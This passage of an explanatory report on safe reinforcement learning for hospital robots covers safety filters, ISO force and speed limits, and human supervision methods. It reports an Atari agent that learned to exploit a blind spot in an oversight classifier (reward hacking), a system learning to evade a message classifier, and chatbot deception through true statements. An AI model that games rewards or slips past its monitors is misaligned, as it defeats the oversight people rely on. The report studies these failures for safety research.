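A bed parked behind the robot could block any retreat. Even in an empty corridor, the robot soon runs out of allowed actions, because its top speed is 1.0 m/s. If the person keeps walking and the robot retreats only as fast as it must, the gap shrinks to 1.1 m in about half a second. After that, even full speed is too slow, and a second later the person is within 0.5 m. Most people would step aside long before then, but keeping the distance would then depend on them rather than on the filter.

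### Violations during training

Oh and colleagues counted violations throughout training. Over 100,000 time steps, a simulated car learned to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In a second task, it learned over 150,000 steps to drive fast around a circle inside a wall.

Before each action, the best filter simulated the car taking it and then following an emergency policy. If the car could stop safely, the filter allowed the action. Otherwise, the emergency policy took over. With this filter, the car had no violations in any of the five training runs on either task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with ordinary reinforcement learning or constrained learning. Constrained learning had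 the most violations on the pillar task.

Oh and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter does not lower the reward a system can eventually reach. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it could lead to a position from which no policy can be sure of avoiding disaster. The best safe policy would never take such an action, so blocking it does not reduce that policy's reward. The proof assumes that the environment responds to the robot in the same way throughout training, which is true of pillars but not of hospital staff, who adapt to the robots.

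A shield is a related method for tasks that break down into a manageable number of situations. It calculates the risk of every action in every situation beforehand and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shielded and unshielded agents in a grid with lava tiles. The shielded agents, with a risk threshold of 1% or 0.1%, had only a few violations. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the limit throughout training, so its reward was a poor measure of its safety.

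A filter works well only if its model is accurate. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on barrier filters that use learned models of motion. One of them kept a simulated cart with a balancing pole within its limits from early in training. On two harder simulated robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, the filter failed to enforce a speed limit, even with further training.

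Policies can also come to depend on their filters. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a simulated agent trained with only a barrier filter did well with the filter on but much worse without it. Adding a reward for respecting the limit produced a policy that could reach its goal even without the filter. A hospital would do best to use both the filter and the reward, so that if the filter fails, the policy has already been trained to respect the limit.

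Training a robot on examples of safe movement is a poor substitute for a safety filter. In tabletop tests reported in *CarryOn* (2026), a robot policy still had violations in 52.6% of episodes after fine-tuning on 19,664 safe demonstrations. With another policy, the CarryOn filter left violations in 17.2% of episodes, compared with 42.0% under an earlier filter. But the robot completed its task without a violation in only 14.8% of episodes, so it often avoided violations without finishing the task. These tests took place after training, so they don't measure how many violations either filter would have prevented during it.

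### Recovery policies and predictors of danger

Some dangers have no formula as simple as distance minus 0.5 m. For example, it is hard to list in advance every push that might knock a glass off a table. A developer can instead train one network to predict danger and another, called the recovery policy, to get the system out of it.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, did this with a Franka robot arm. They collected demonstrations of successes, of failures, and of avoiding or escaping near-failures. They trained the task policy on the successes and the recovery policy on the demonstrations of avoiding or escaping near-failures. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, on both successes and failures.

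The robot then continued learning by trial and error. Before each action, the world model predicted the next few steps and added up the chances of failure, with later steps counting for less. For example, if the predicted chances for the next three steps are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, and the discount factor is 0.9, the total is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.146. If the developer had set the limit at 0.10, the recovery policy would act instead of the task policy. The task policy kept learning, but the world model and recovery policy stayed fixed, partly because there was too little failure data to keep training the recovery policy safely.

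The physical tasks were pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and playing a form of football within a boundary. Failures that required human intervention fell by 73.1% on average during learning, while task performance rose by 11.3%. This is one of the best recent results for a physical robot, because Li and colleagues counted failures while the robot was learning rather than only afterwards. About 27 of every 100 failures still happened, which may be acceptable when a failure breaks a glass but not when it injures a patient.

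The predictor must be trained on examples of danger as well as safety, because if it were trained only on successes, it could get a perfect score by predicting "safe" every time. A developer can collect failures from a robot arm by letting it break a few glasses, but a hospital can't collect them by harming patients. It could instead use simulators, padded dummies and records of near misses. Supervisors would add more examples when they blocked bad actions. The predictor could still miss dangers unlike those in its training data, such as a drip line trailing behind a patient.

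### A robot working beside a person

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a safety method called ATACOM with a person in the robot's workspace. ATACOM reinterprets the policy's outputs so that the policy can choose only movements that respect the limits. Far from any limit, the robot has its full range of movement. As it approaches one, it can move less towards that limit but can still move along it.

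The robot, a TIAGo++, learned in a simulator to deliver a cup of water upright while a person worked at the same table. The researchers had recorded about 18,000 data points of somebody moving near a table without regard for the robot, and they replayed the recording from a random starting point in each episode. A neural network calculated the distance from points on the robot to the surface of the person's body. Over 2 million training steps, the robot collided an average of 9.2 times, with a wide spread (± 8.11).

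The researchers then moved the trained policy to a physical robot and ran 25 trials. They told the person to ignore the robot, for instance by looking at a phone while reaching for an object. The cup contained sugar instead of water. The robot succeeded in 24 of the 25 trials (96%) and never hit the person. Its minimum distance from the person averaged 18.5 cm.

Liu and colleagues describe the result as "100% safety", but 25 trials can't establish that. Even if the true collision rate were 11%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 25 trials. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because a motion-capture system tracked the person's body precisely, and ordinary corridors don't have one. And because the robot learned in simulation, the experiment shows that a person can work beside the trained policy but doesn't show that the robot could have learned beside that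 person.

Another of their results suggests that learning is not always worth the effort. In a simulated room, the robot had to reach a goal without hitting another moving robot that ignored it. A simple hand-written controller beat the learned policy when both used the same safety method. A developer who only wants the hospital robots to get past people without collisions should test a controller like this first.

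Researchers have since used ATACOM to fine-tune a policy on a physical air hockey robot, according to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper also warns that the safety layer slows learning, particularly at the beginning. This is compatible with the proof by Oh and colleagues, which concerns the reward a system can eventually reach, not how long it takes to get there. Slow learning matters in a hospital because people have to put up with an unskilled robot for longer.

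### What each guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the sensors are accurate. If a robot's sensors overestimate every distance by 20 cm, the filter will stop it 0.3 m from a person while recording 0.5 m. The developer can allow for this by raising the limit to 0.7 m, but no margin helps with somebody the sensors can't detect, such as a nurse about to run around a corner.

The guarantee also needs a model of how people move. A filter that treats an approaching person as stationary will let the robot drive towards them at 1.0 m/s from 1.5 m away. If the person is walking at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 65 cm in the quarter of a second before the robot chooses its next action. If the developer instead assumes that anyone might start walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s at any moment, the robot has to back away from everyone within 2.1 m, including people who are seated. The developer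 has to choose an assumption between these extremes, and the guarantee holds only as long as people move as the developer assumed.

A safe action also has to be available. Stopping worked for the simulated car because the pillars did not move. In a corridor, stopping could put the robot in the path of an emergency bed, and the only other option might be to reverse into somebody. The guarantee of Wendl and colleagues' method similarly relies on a cautious policy that can take over in time. Vignola and colleagues use no such fallback, but they assume that at least one policy stays within the budget under every model of the car that is plausible at the start.

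Finally, Eder and colleagues point out that an automatic monitor can check behaviour only against requirements that a developer has encoded in a suitable form. A distance limit suits this well because a sensor can measure distance, distance changes gradually, and 0.5 m means the same thing for every visitor. In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) observes that most work on safe reinforcement learning uses simple checks of this kind, such as whether a robot has fallen over, and that people are bad at turning their preferences into a precise objective.

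### Offence, pressure and deception

Harmful speech is harder to limit than a robot's distance from people. Whether a remark offends depends on who hears it, who is speaking and what came before. A chatbot that asks an elderly patient "Do you need help with that?" may seem kind the first time and insulting the fifth. A list of banned words will catch slurs but not condescension. The filter for distance relies on a rate of change, which works because a robot approaches a person gradually. Such a filter can't work for conversation, where adding the word "not" can reverse what a sentence means.

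Pressure usually builds up over many messages. Ten reminders in an hour to take a medicine can amount to pressure, even if each is harmless on its own and they are all worded the same. Whether such persistence is acceptable also depends on whose interests it serves, since the same persistence that helps a patient finish a course of antibiotics could push them into a purchase. Gu and colleagues note that it is hard to find a meaningful training signal for such judgements when behaviour has long-term effects that nobody can predict.

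Deception depends on what the listener comes to believe, so a system can mislead someone using only true statements. For example, a hospital chatbot might tell a patient with a poor prognosis that "most patients recover quickly." A filter could block this only if it had the patient's prognosis and could predict what the patient would conclude from the answer. It would also need a safe fallback for when it blocks an answer. A robot can usually stop moving safely, but it is unsafe for a chatbot to go silent when a patient asks about chest pain.

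A developer could train a classifier to score each message for offence or deception and block those with high scores. This is worth doing, but the system can learn to send harmful messages that the classifier misses, as happened with the booking tool in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

Simple limits that a program can check are more reliable. For example, the hospital could cap reminders at two a day, or allow the chatbot to quote test results only from the patient's record. The cap guarantees that no patient gets a third reminder in a day, but a system rewarded for getting patients to comply can still learn to make the two it sends as frightening as possible.

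## Limits on speed, force and reach

If a hospital robot's sensors miss a nurse running around a corner, a filter that relies on those sensors will not prevent a collision. How badly she is hurt depends on the robot's speed, its weight and the hardness of its surface. A developer can limit all three in advance, either in the robot's body or in a separate safety controller that the learned policy cannot change. The wheels will then stay within the speed cap whatever speed the policy outputs.

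Such a cap holds for every policy, so the developer doesn't have to prove it again after each update, provided the original test covered the worst case. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, calls for new force measurements after a change of program. A factory robot repeats a fixed path, so its testers measure the collisions possible on that path, and a new program can create others. Because a learning robot has no fixed path, its developer would have to measure collisions at the highest speed, with the heaviest load and against the hardest edge, so that no later policy could cause a worse one. A new gripper or worn brakes would still require another test.

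### Limits in the body and limits in software

Hardware limits come from how the robot is built. Light limbs carry little energy, and a compliant drive, which has a spring between the motor and the joint, gives way when the limb hits something. A weak motor can't push hard, whatever the software commands. These limits don't depend on sensors or software, but operators can't relax them when nobody is near the robot.

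Software limits are more flexible. The hospital could allow 1.0 m/s in a service tunnel and 0.3 m/s outside the children's ward. But the manufacturer has to show that the software will work when needed, and ordinary driving code does not qualify. DGUV asks for safety functions that reach performance level d, the second-highest of five levels, on hardware that no single fault can disable. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Twenty robots running day and night would take nearly six years to accumulate a million hours.

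Some safety requirements are less strict for weak robots. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, has a separate class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Their controls usually have to reach only level b, which permits up to ten dangerous failures per million hours.

It makes sense to limit a learning robot's speed, force and reach through both hardware and software. The hardware can keep the worst collision survivable, and the software can set tighter limits wherever people are present. The learning program must not be able to change the software limits.

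### Keeping enough distance to stop

The usual methods for calculating such limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the specification's requirements are now part of ISO 10218. However, ANSI's *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package* still includes the 2016 document alongside the new edition of ISO 10218.

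One method, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough from people that it can always stop before touching them. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a simple version of the formula:

distance = (robot speed + human speed) × reaction time + (robot speed ÷ 2 + human speed) × stopping time + margins

The second term uses half the robot's speed because a robot that brakes at a constant rate averages half its initial speed while stopping. Suppose a hospital robot is moving at 1.0 m/s towards somebody walking at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and the margins for sensor error and an outstretched arm total 0.2 m.

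| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| The robot travels before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| The robot travels while braking | 1.0 ÷ 2 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Margins | | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, which the developer can reduce only by making the robot react and stop sooner. At half speed (0.5 m/s), the same brakes would stop the robot in 0.15 seconds and the distance would shrink to 0.69 m, so the robot could keep driving in a corridor where people pass 0.9 m away. For a nurse running at 3 m/s, the full-speed distance rises to 1.65 m.

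The formula must use the longest possible reaction time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that developers must include the software's worst-case running time and allow for hardware faults. If the neural network that detects people usually takes 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.3, the hospital robot needs a separation of 1.61 m. The paper's framework leaves out the robot's stopping distance because it is designed to avoid stops altogether. Omitting it would be risky in a corridor, where the robot will sometimes have to stop.

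Some rules use a fixed distance instead. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) describes an ISO report on robots in public places that sets a "shy distance" from bystanders who are untrained and not paying attention. A fixed distance is easier to check, but it has to be large enough for the fastest robot, so it will be larger than a slow one needs.

Separation monitoring guarantees only that the robot is stationary by the time of contact. Somebody looking at a phone can still walk into it.

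### Limiting the force of a collision

The other method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps it gentle. It treats the body as a spring. When the spring is fully compressed, it has absorbed the energy of the collision:

½ × μ × v² = ½ × F² ÷ k

Here v is the robot's speed towards the person, F is the peak force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass, μ, combines the two colliding masses as (person × robot) ÷ (person + robot). Rearranging gives the highest permitted speed:

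maximum speed = permitted force ÷ √(μ × k)

For the chest, DGUV lists a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a limit of 140 newtons (N) when the robot clamps the person against something. The limit doubles to 280 N for a brief impact from which the person can recoil. Suppose 40 kg of the person's body moves with the chest and the robot weighs 15 kg. The reduced mass is 10.9 kg, so the maximum speed is 280 ÷ √(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 m/s. The invented hospital's robots travel at up to 1.0 m/s, nearly twice that.

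| Robot's mass | Maximum speed | Peak force at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 kg | 1.00 m/s | 280 N |
| 15 kg | 0.54 m/s | 522 N |
| 50 kg | 0.38 m/s | 745 N |
| 100 kg | 0.33 m/s | 845 N |

Padding lets the robot go faster. By the same calculation, a 15 kg robot could travel at 1.0 m/s if its padding compressed by about 3 cm under a force of 280 N. At the same speed, a 100 kg robot would need padding that compressed by about 9 cm.

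Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, use the same relation between force and speed but call it a considerable simplification, because real tissue does not behave like an ideal spring. They add that other researchers have found its estimates good. Hoffmann (2024) points out in lecture slides that the ISO model is conservative in assuming that all the energy goes into the part of the body that was hit. The formula is still only for choosing a starting speed, and DGUV wants testers to measure the collision unless they already have good data on the forces involved.

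Different parts of the body have different limits.

| Body region | Force while clamped | Force in a brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N |

A low delivery robot is more likely to hit a shin than a chest. Shins are stiffer, at 60,000 N/m, so with the same masses the maximum speed would be only 0.32 m/s.

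DGUV also says that the layout should rule out contact with the head. In a factory, engineers can do this by limiting the robot's reach, for instance to below the workers' shoulders. A hospital robot 1.2 m tall can't reach a standing adult's face, but it is level with the face of a small child or somebody in a wheelchair. The developer could keep the robot out of the children's ward and stop it from extending an arm while driving, though children also visit other wards.

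A speed cap alone does not protect someone the robot has pinned against a wall, because a slow machine with strong motors can still crush them. The developer also has to cap the pushing force and give the trapped person a way out, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

Pressure has a separate limit because a small contact area concentrates the force. For the breastbone, the limit in a brief impact is 240 N/cm². A force of 280 N spread over 10 cm² produces 28 N/cm², but the same force through a 1 cm² corner produces 280 N/cm², which exceeds the limit.

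### Whose pain set the limits

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a small, square-edged plunger against 100 people until the pressure began to hurt. DGUV reports that the limit for each body part is the third quartile. If that means the third quartile of the participants' pain thresholds, about three quarters of them felt pain at or below the limit. This seems to conflict with the principle, described by Behrens and colleagues, that contact must not go beyond the onset of pain.

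The force limits come from 180 publications, which researchers searched for forces too small to cause even minor injuries. DGUV considers the limits sufficiently conservative, but Behrens and colleagues call most of them preliminary because nobody had verified the underlying data.

To get better numbers, the researchers tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. A hand-cranked device slowly pressed on each point, and a pendulum struck it at gradually increasing speeds, until the participant reported slight pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense up before an impact. The researchers left out the neck muscle because doctors feared that blows there could damage nerves. They found that men and women have different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, and propose limits that account for this. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that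 the committees responsible for the standards have received newer measurements like these.

Other studies tested only men. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, measured 90 Korean men. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, which tested 40 men, pain began at average forces of 24 to 107 N, depending on the part of the body. Most of the clamping limits are higher than these forces, but the comparison is rough because pain depends heavily on the shape of the contact. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed metal blocks of three sizes against the arms of only 11 men, aged 23 to 58. Near the elbow, pain began at about 20 N with the smallest block, 64 N with the middle one and 32 N with the largest.

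Most of these measurements are of people of working age, but a hospital robot will also meet many people who are older or younger. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier research in which older people felt pain at lower pressures. In a footnote to its draft service-robot standard, ISO (2024) also tells designers to consider whether data on how fast people approach machines apply to elderly people and children.

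Pain may also be the wrong measure for a frail patient. A push that doesn't hurt can still knock somebody off their crutches, and the fall can break a hip. DGUV says that a robot must not knock a worker over, but its table gives no separate force limit for this. A cautious developer could halve the permitted force, which would also halve the maximum speed, from 0.54 to 0.27 m/s, but the hospital should treat these lower limits as guesses.

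### When stopping makes a robot fall

Separation monitoring relies on a robot being safe once it stops. A four-wheeled cart usually is, but a two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If the power fails, it can fall on somebody. Prather and Keller explain in their report that locking the joints doesn't solve this, because engineers have to assume that the locked pose is unstable.

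The report draws on a database of more than 160 humanoid models. They average 163 cm tall and 66 kg, and all but two companies cover them in hard metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Capping a robot's walking speed does little to reduce the energy of a fall. If the centre of mass of a robot of average weight drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 520 joules, roughly 70 times the kinetic energy of a 15 kg delivery robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The top of a falling rigid pole of average robot height would hit the floor at nearly 7 m/s.

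The robot can also hurt people while trying not to fall, by stepping sideways or swinging an arm into somebody. Most safety standards require that stopping a machine create no new hazards, which is hard to guarantee when the robot needs several footsteps to stop. The reliability of its balancing is also hard to measure. Engineers normally rate safety functions by dangerous failures per hour, but whether a robot falls depends on the floor, its movement and who bumps into it. Prather and Keller found no standard test of how reliably a robot balances.

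In August 2026, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* quoted similar warnings from Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley. He said humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall over, and may thrash and hit somebody while trying to get up. They can also pinch a person who tries to lift them. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said.

Tau Robotics uses humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco, and its remote technicians can shut one down by making it lie on the floor. A robot that is lying down can't fall on anyone, but it needs power and working balance to lie down, so this method doesn't help in a sudden power failure. Some humanoids have a wheeled base instead of legs, which seems the better choice for a hospital with lifts and level floors.

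### Standards for robots outside factories

The factory standards don't cover the hospital's robots. ISO 10218-2, which covers complete robot applications, excludes service robots, patient care and places open to the public (ISO, 2025). ISO/TS 15066 doesn't apply to non-industrial robots either, although ISO says its principles can be useful for them. The hospital's developer can therefore use the formulas as a guide, but following them would not show that the robot meets a standard.

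The closest fit is ISO 13482, which covers service robots. The draft revision applies to personal and professional robots that travel at up to 20 km/h, but not to medical devices. It adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, both relevant to a hospital. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but still listed it as under development in June 2026, so the 2014 edition remained the published one.

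ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which experts comment on the text. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO refers designers of other mobile robots to standards such as ISO 13482. According to Prather and Keller's report, ISO 13482 tells designers to minimise instability and refers to wheelchair tests, which do not cover machines that balance by taking steps.

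### What the limits cost

A 200 m trip takes a robot 200 seconds at 1.0 m/s and 373 seconds at 0.54 m/s. To make the same number of deliveries at the lower speed, the hospital's robots would have to spend nearly twice as many hours driving among people. If encounters rose in proportion, there would be about 3,700 a day instead of 2,000, which would create more chances for a collision, though each collision would be gentler.

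Weak motors rule out some jobs. A 100 kg robot that can push with only 140 N uses about 80 N of that to hold its own weight on a ramp that rises one metre in twelve. On the way down, its weight adds 80 N to the push, so the motors would have to be weaker still to keep the clamping force under 140 N. A robot this weak cannot push an occupied bed up the ramp or lift a patient. According to Prather and Keller's report, helping an elderly person out of bed is currently beyond the collaborative standard.

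*Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* reports that collaborative arms cost 50% to over 100% more than ordinary industrial ones and are slower and less precise. It recommends adding sensors to an ordinary robot instead. This is reasonable in a workshop, but it makes people's safety depend entirely on those sensors.

Separation monitoring delays a robot's work whenever something comes near. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* describes a robot that has to slow down whether a person, a vehicle or another robot enters its workspace. A hospital robot could save time by slowing only for people, but if it mistook a patient in a wheelchair for a linen trolley, it would not slow down for that patient.

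Limits also narrow what a robot can learn. The 0.5 m/s limit may have had this effect on the robot that Nagahisa and colleagues trained to keep left. A robot that always stops 1.09 m from people never learns how they react to a closer pass, and data collected at 0.5 m/s are of little use for predicting how they would react at 1.0 m/s. This is usually acceptable in a hospital, since the robot does not need to know how close it can get before a patient flinches.

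The developer also has to record what the robot did, not only what its policy proposed. Suppose the policy outputs 1.0 m/s, the safety controller cuts this to 0.5 m/s, and the encounter goes well. If the speed is recorded as 1.0 m/s in the training data, the policy will learn that driving fast near people brings a high reward. The speed cap would keep this mistake from doing much damage until somebody raised it.

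### Harm without force

A robot can obey every limit on speed and force and still hurt somebody, for example if a gentle bump spills hot tea on a patient's lap. ISO 10218-2 does not cover dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal, and no contact limit restricts how hot a drink may be. A hospital would have to set its own rule, such as requiring lids.

Sharp objects pose a similar problem. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot would be acceptable if it were handling a knife. The pressure limits should rule this out, but only if testers measure the robot with the knife in its gripper. They could miss a similar hazard in a hospital robot that usually carries linen but might one day carry scissors.

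A robot can also cause a fall without touching anyone. If it comes around a corner silently, a patient on crutches may jump back and lose their balance. The draft of ISO 13482 deals with mental stress and people's awareness of the robot in separate clauses, because a force sensor can't detect either. A quiet warning sound or a light projected on the floor ahead may help more than slowing the robot further.

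Finally, a robot can block a fire exit even when it is stationary and exerts no force. If its brakes lock when the power fails, a nurse may be unable to push a 100 kg robot aside. The draft therefore includes a clause on moving robots in emergencies, and the hospital's robots would need a brake release that anyone can find and use without training.

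## Human supervision during learning

A speed cap makes collisions gentler, and a filter keeps a robot away from people its sensors detect. Neither detects that the robot is following a frightened patient down a corridor or has approached a doctor who is giving a family bad news. A person watching would see the problem at once, which makes human supervision the most flexible way to limit a learning system's errors. But it is expensive, and it tends to become less reliable the longer nothing goes wrong.

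### When the supervisor can step in

What a supervisor can prevent depends on the timing, and so does the effect of a moment's inattention.

| Form of supervision | If the supervisor does nothing | Attention it takes | Errors it can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The system waits | A decision for every action | Any error the supervisor recognises in the proposal |
| Veto within a short delay | The system goes ahead | A glance at every proposal, a response to the bad ones | Errors the supervisor recognises within the delay |
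| Takeover during the action | The system carries on | Constant watching, with occasional bursts of work | Errors that build up slowly enough for a person to react |
| Review afterwards | Nothing changes | As much as the developer chooses, since reviewers can sample | Only repetitions of the same error |

Crowd workers vetted the Instagram agent's questions before it asked them. Such advance approval suits a system that can wait. With a veto, the system proceeds unless the supervisor objects, so the supervisor need not answer every good proposal, but every proposal also goes ahead when the supervisor is away.

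Takeover comes even later. Suppose a supervisor watching one of the invented hospital's robots needs 1.5 seconds to notice a danger and press the stop button. At 1.0 m/s, the robot travels 1.5 m in that time and, with the brakes assumed earlier, another 15 cm while stopping. The supervisor can stop the robot in time if it is slowly boxing in a patient, but not if it is a metre from a nurse when she comes around the corner.

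### A tutor robot that proposed its actions

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested the veto with children (*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, 2019). They argue that a robot should not learn to deal with people through free exploration. Simulators reproduce human behaviour too poorly to replace practice with real people, but a robot that behaves badly can lose people's trust, and then the interaction often breaks down for good. The robot's behaviour therefore has to be acceptable from the start, even if it isn't yet very good.

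In a method called SPARC, the robot begins with no policy and a human teacher operates it by remote control. The robot learns from her choices and soon starts proposing actions on her tablet. She can confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose another action. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay.

A child sat at a large touchscreen with a small humanoid robot, a NAO, and played a game about food webs, trying to keep ten animals alive by moving them to their food. The robot could choose among 655 actions, such as congratulating the child, repeating a rule or moving a mouse closer to some wheat. It based its choice on 210 inputs, including each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something.

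The robot stored each of the teacher's decisions as an example with a score of +1 or −1, along with the inputs she had marked as relevant. It then proposed actions whose stored examples resembled the current situation. For example, if she had encouraged a child who had not fed an animal for ten seconds, and had marked the time since the last feeding as relevant, the robot would propose encouragement at the next such pause and ignore the other 209 inputs.

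The researchers divided 75 children, aged 8 to 10, into three groups of 25. One group played with a passive robot that only gave instructions, and another with a robot that was learning under a teacher's supervision. The third group played with an autonomous robot, which used the policy learned in the supervised sessions and acted on its proposals without anyone checking them. The teacher was a psychology PhD student who did not know the hypotheses or how the algorithm worked, though she later became one of the paper's authors.

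After a little over three hours of teaching, spread across 25 children, the autonomous robot congratulated, encouraged and reminded children at about the same intervals after a feeding as the teacher had. It used the same kinds of action, but in different proportions. Children discovered more of the correct links between animals and food with the supervised or autonomous robot than with the passive one. They also kept the animals alive longer with the supervised robot, but the evidence for this effect was weaker with the autonomous robot.

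None of this helped the children learn more. On tests before and after the game, they gained 12% of the knowledge they had been missing with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the autonomous one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Senft and colleagues concede that a hand-written policy, or even a random one, might have done as well as the learned one. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn to imitate its supervisor without acting inappropriately while it learns, but it doesn't show that the supervisor's behaviour was worth imitating.

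### Why the teacher's workload did not fall

Senft and colleagues expected the teacher to have less to do as the robot improved. But across the 25 sessions, the numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she rejected and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant.

According to the log of one session, the robot made eight proposals in the first minute with the 23rd child, or one every seven and a half seconds. The teacher confirmed two, replaced two with actions of her own and postponed the other four. Because she responded to all eight, the rule that silence means consent did not reduce her workload in that minute.

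She wrote in her diary that in the third session she was cancelling everything to keep inappropriate suggestions from getting through. By the 13th she had noticed that the robot often made good suggestions, which she was skipping automatically. Later she found the robot easy to control but wrote that "I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions", even valid ones. The researchers attribute this to the robot making proposals too often, which sometimes left her no time to judge them properly.

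Her automatic cancellations also affected the training data. The algorithm scored every cancelled proposal as −1, so when she rejected a good suggestion because she was busy, the robot learned that the suggestion was bad. Pressure makes supervisors worse at teaching a robot as well as at keeping it safe. Fewer proposals would probably have helped, as would a "not now" button that didn't change the score. With only one teacher, it's hard to tell how much of the pattern came from her own caution.

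### Turning vetoes into an automatic blocker

Another way to reduce the work is to train a program to imitate the supervisor's vetoes. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of this idea. It used three Atari games and defined certain events in them as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong. One of the researchers watched a slowed-down game for about four hours and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The learning agent received a penalty for each blocked action, and the game carried out a safe one instead. A neural network called the Blocker then learned from these decisions and took over from the human.

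Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the character can die in many ways, the Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, and after 16 million frames it found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect that the agent was about to die. This was reward hacking, although nobody had designed the agent to attack the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found errors in the human labels. Correcting these took 20 minutes, and the retrained Blocker let through a twentieth as many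 deaths.

The Blocker also had to stay on permanently. Comparison agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were never blocked kept causing catastrophes throughout training. Once an agent has learned to avoid a danger, its recent experience no longer includes that danger, and further training can make it forget what it learned. In a trained Pong agent, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%.

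Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time this method takes:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Training a blocker takes longer when the learner is safer, because catastrophes are rarer. In Pong, the human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, one observation in 166 was of a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. Collecting them therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent already avoided catastrophes and attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

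The hospital would have the same difficulty. If one encounter in 1,000 includes an action that a supervisor would block, supervisors would have to watch 120,000 encounters, or 60 days of traffic, to collect 120 examples. At five seconds each, that is 167 hours of viewing, even if they could skip everything between encounters. The hospital would probably need more than 120 examples, because that number was enough for a rule as simple as keeping a paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and the ways of upsetting a patient are far more varied.

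### Learning from corrections

A veto indicates only that an action was wrong, while a correction also demonstrates a better one. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns from corrections. A person watches a robot arm practise and takes control with a 3D mouse when the arm gets stuck or is about to fail. The system keeps the arm's own experience in one data store and 20 to 30 human demonstrations in another. It adds corrections to both and draws equally from each at every training step, so the few human examples strongly influence what the arm learns.

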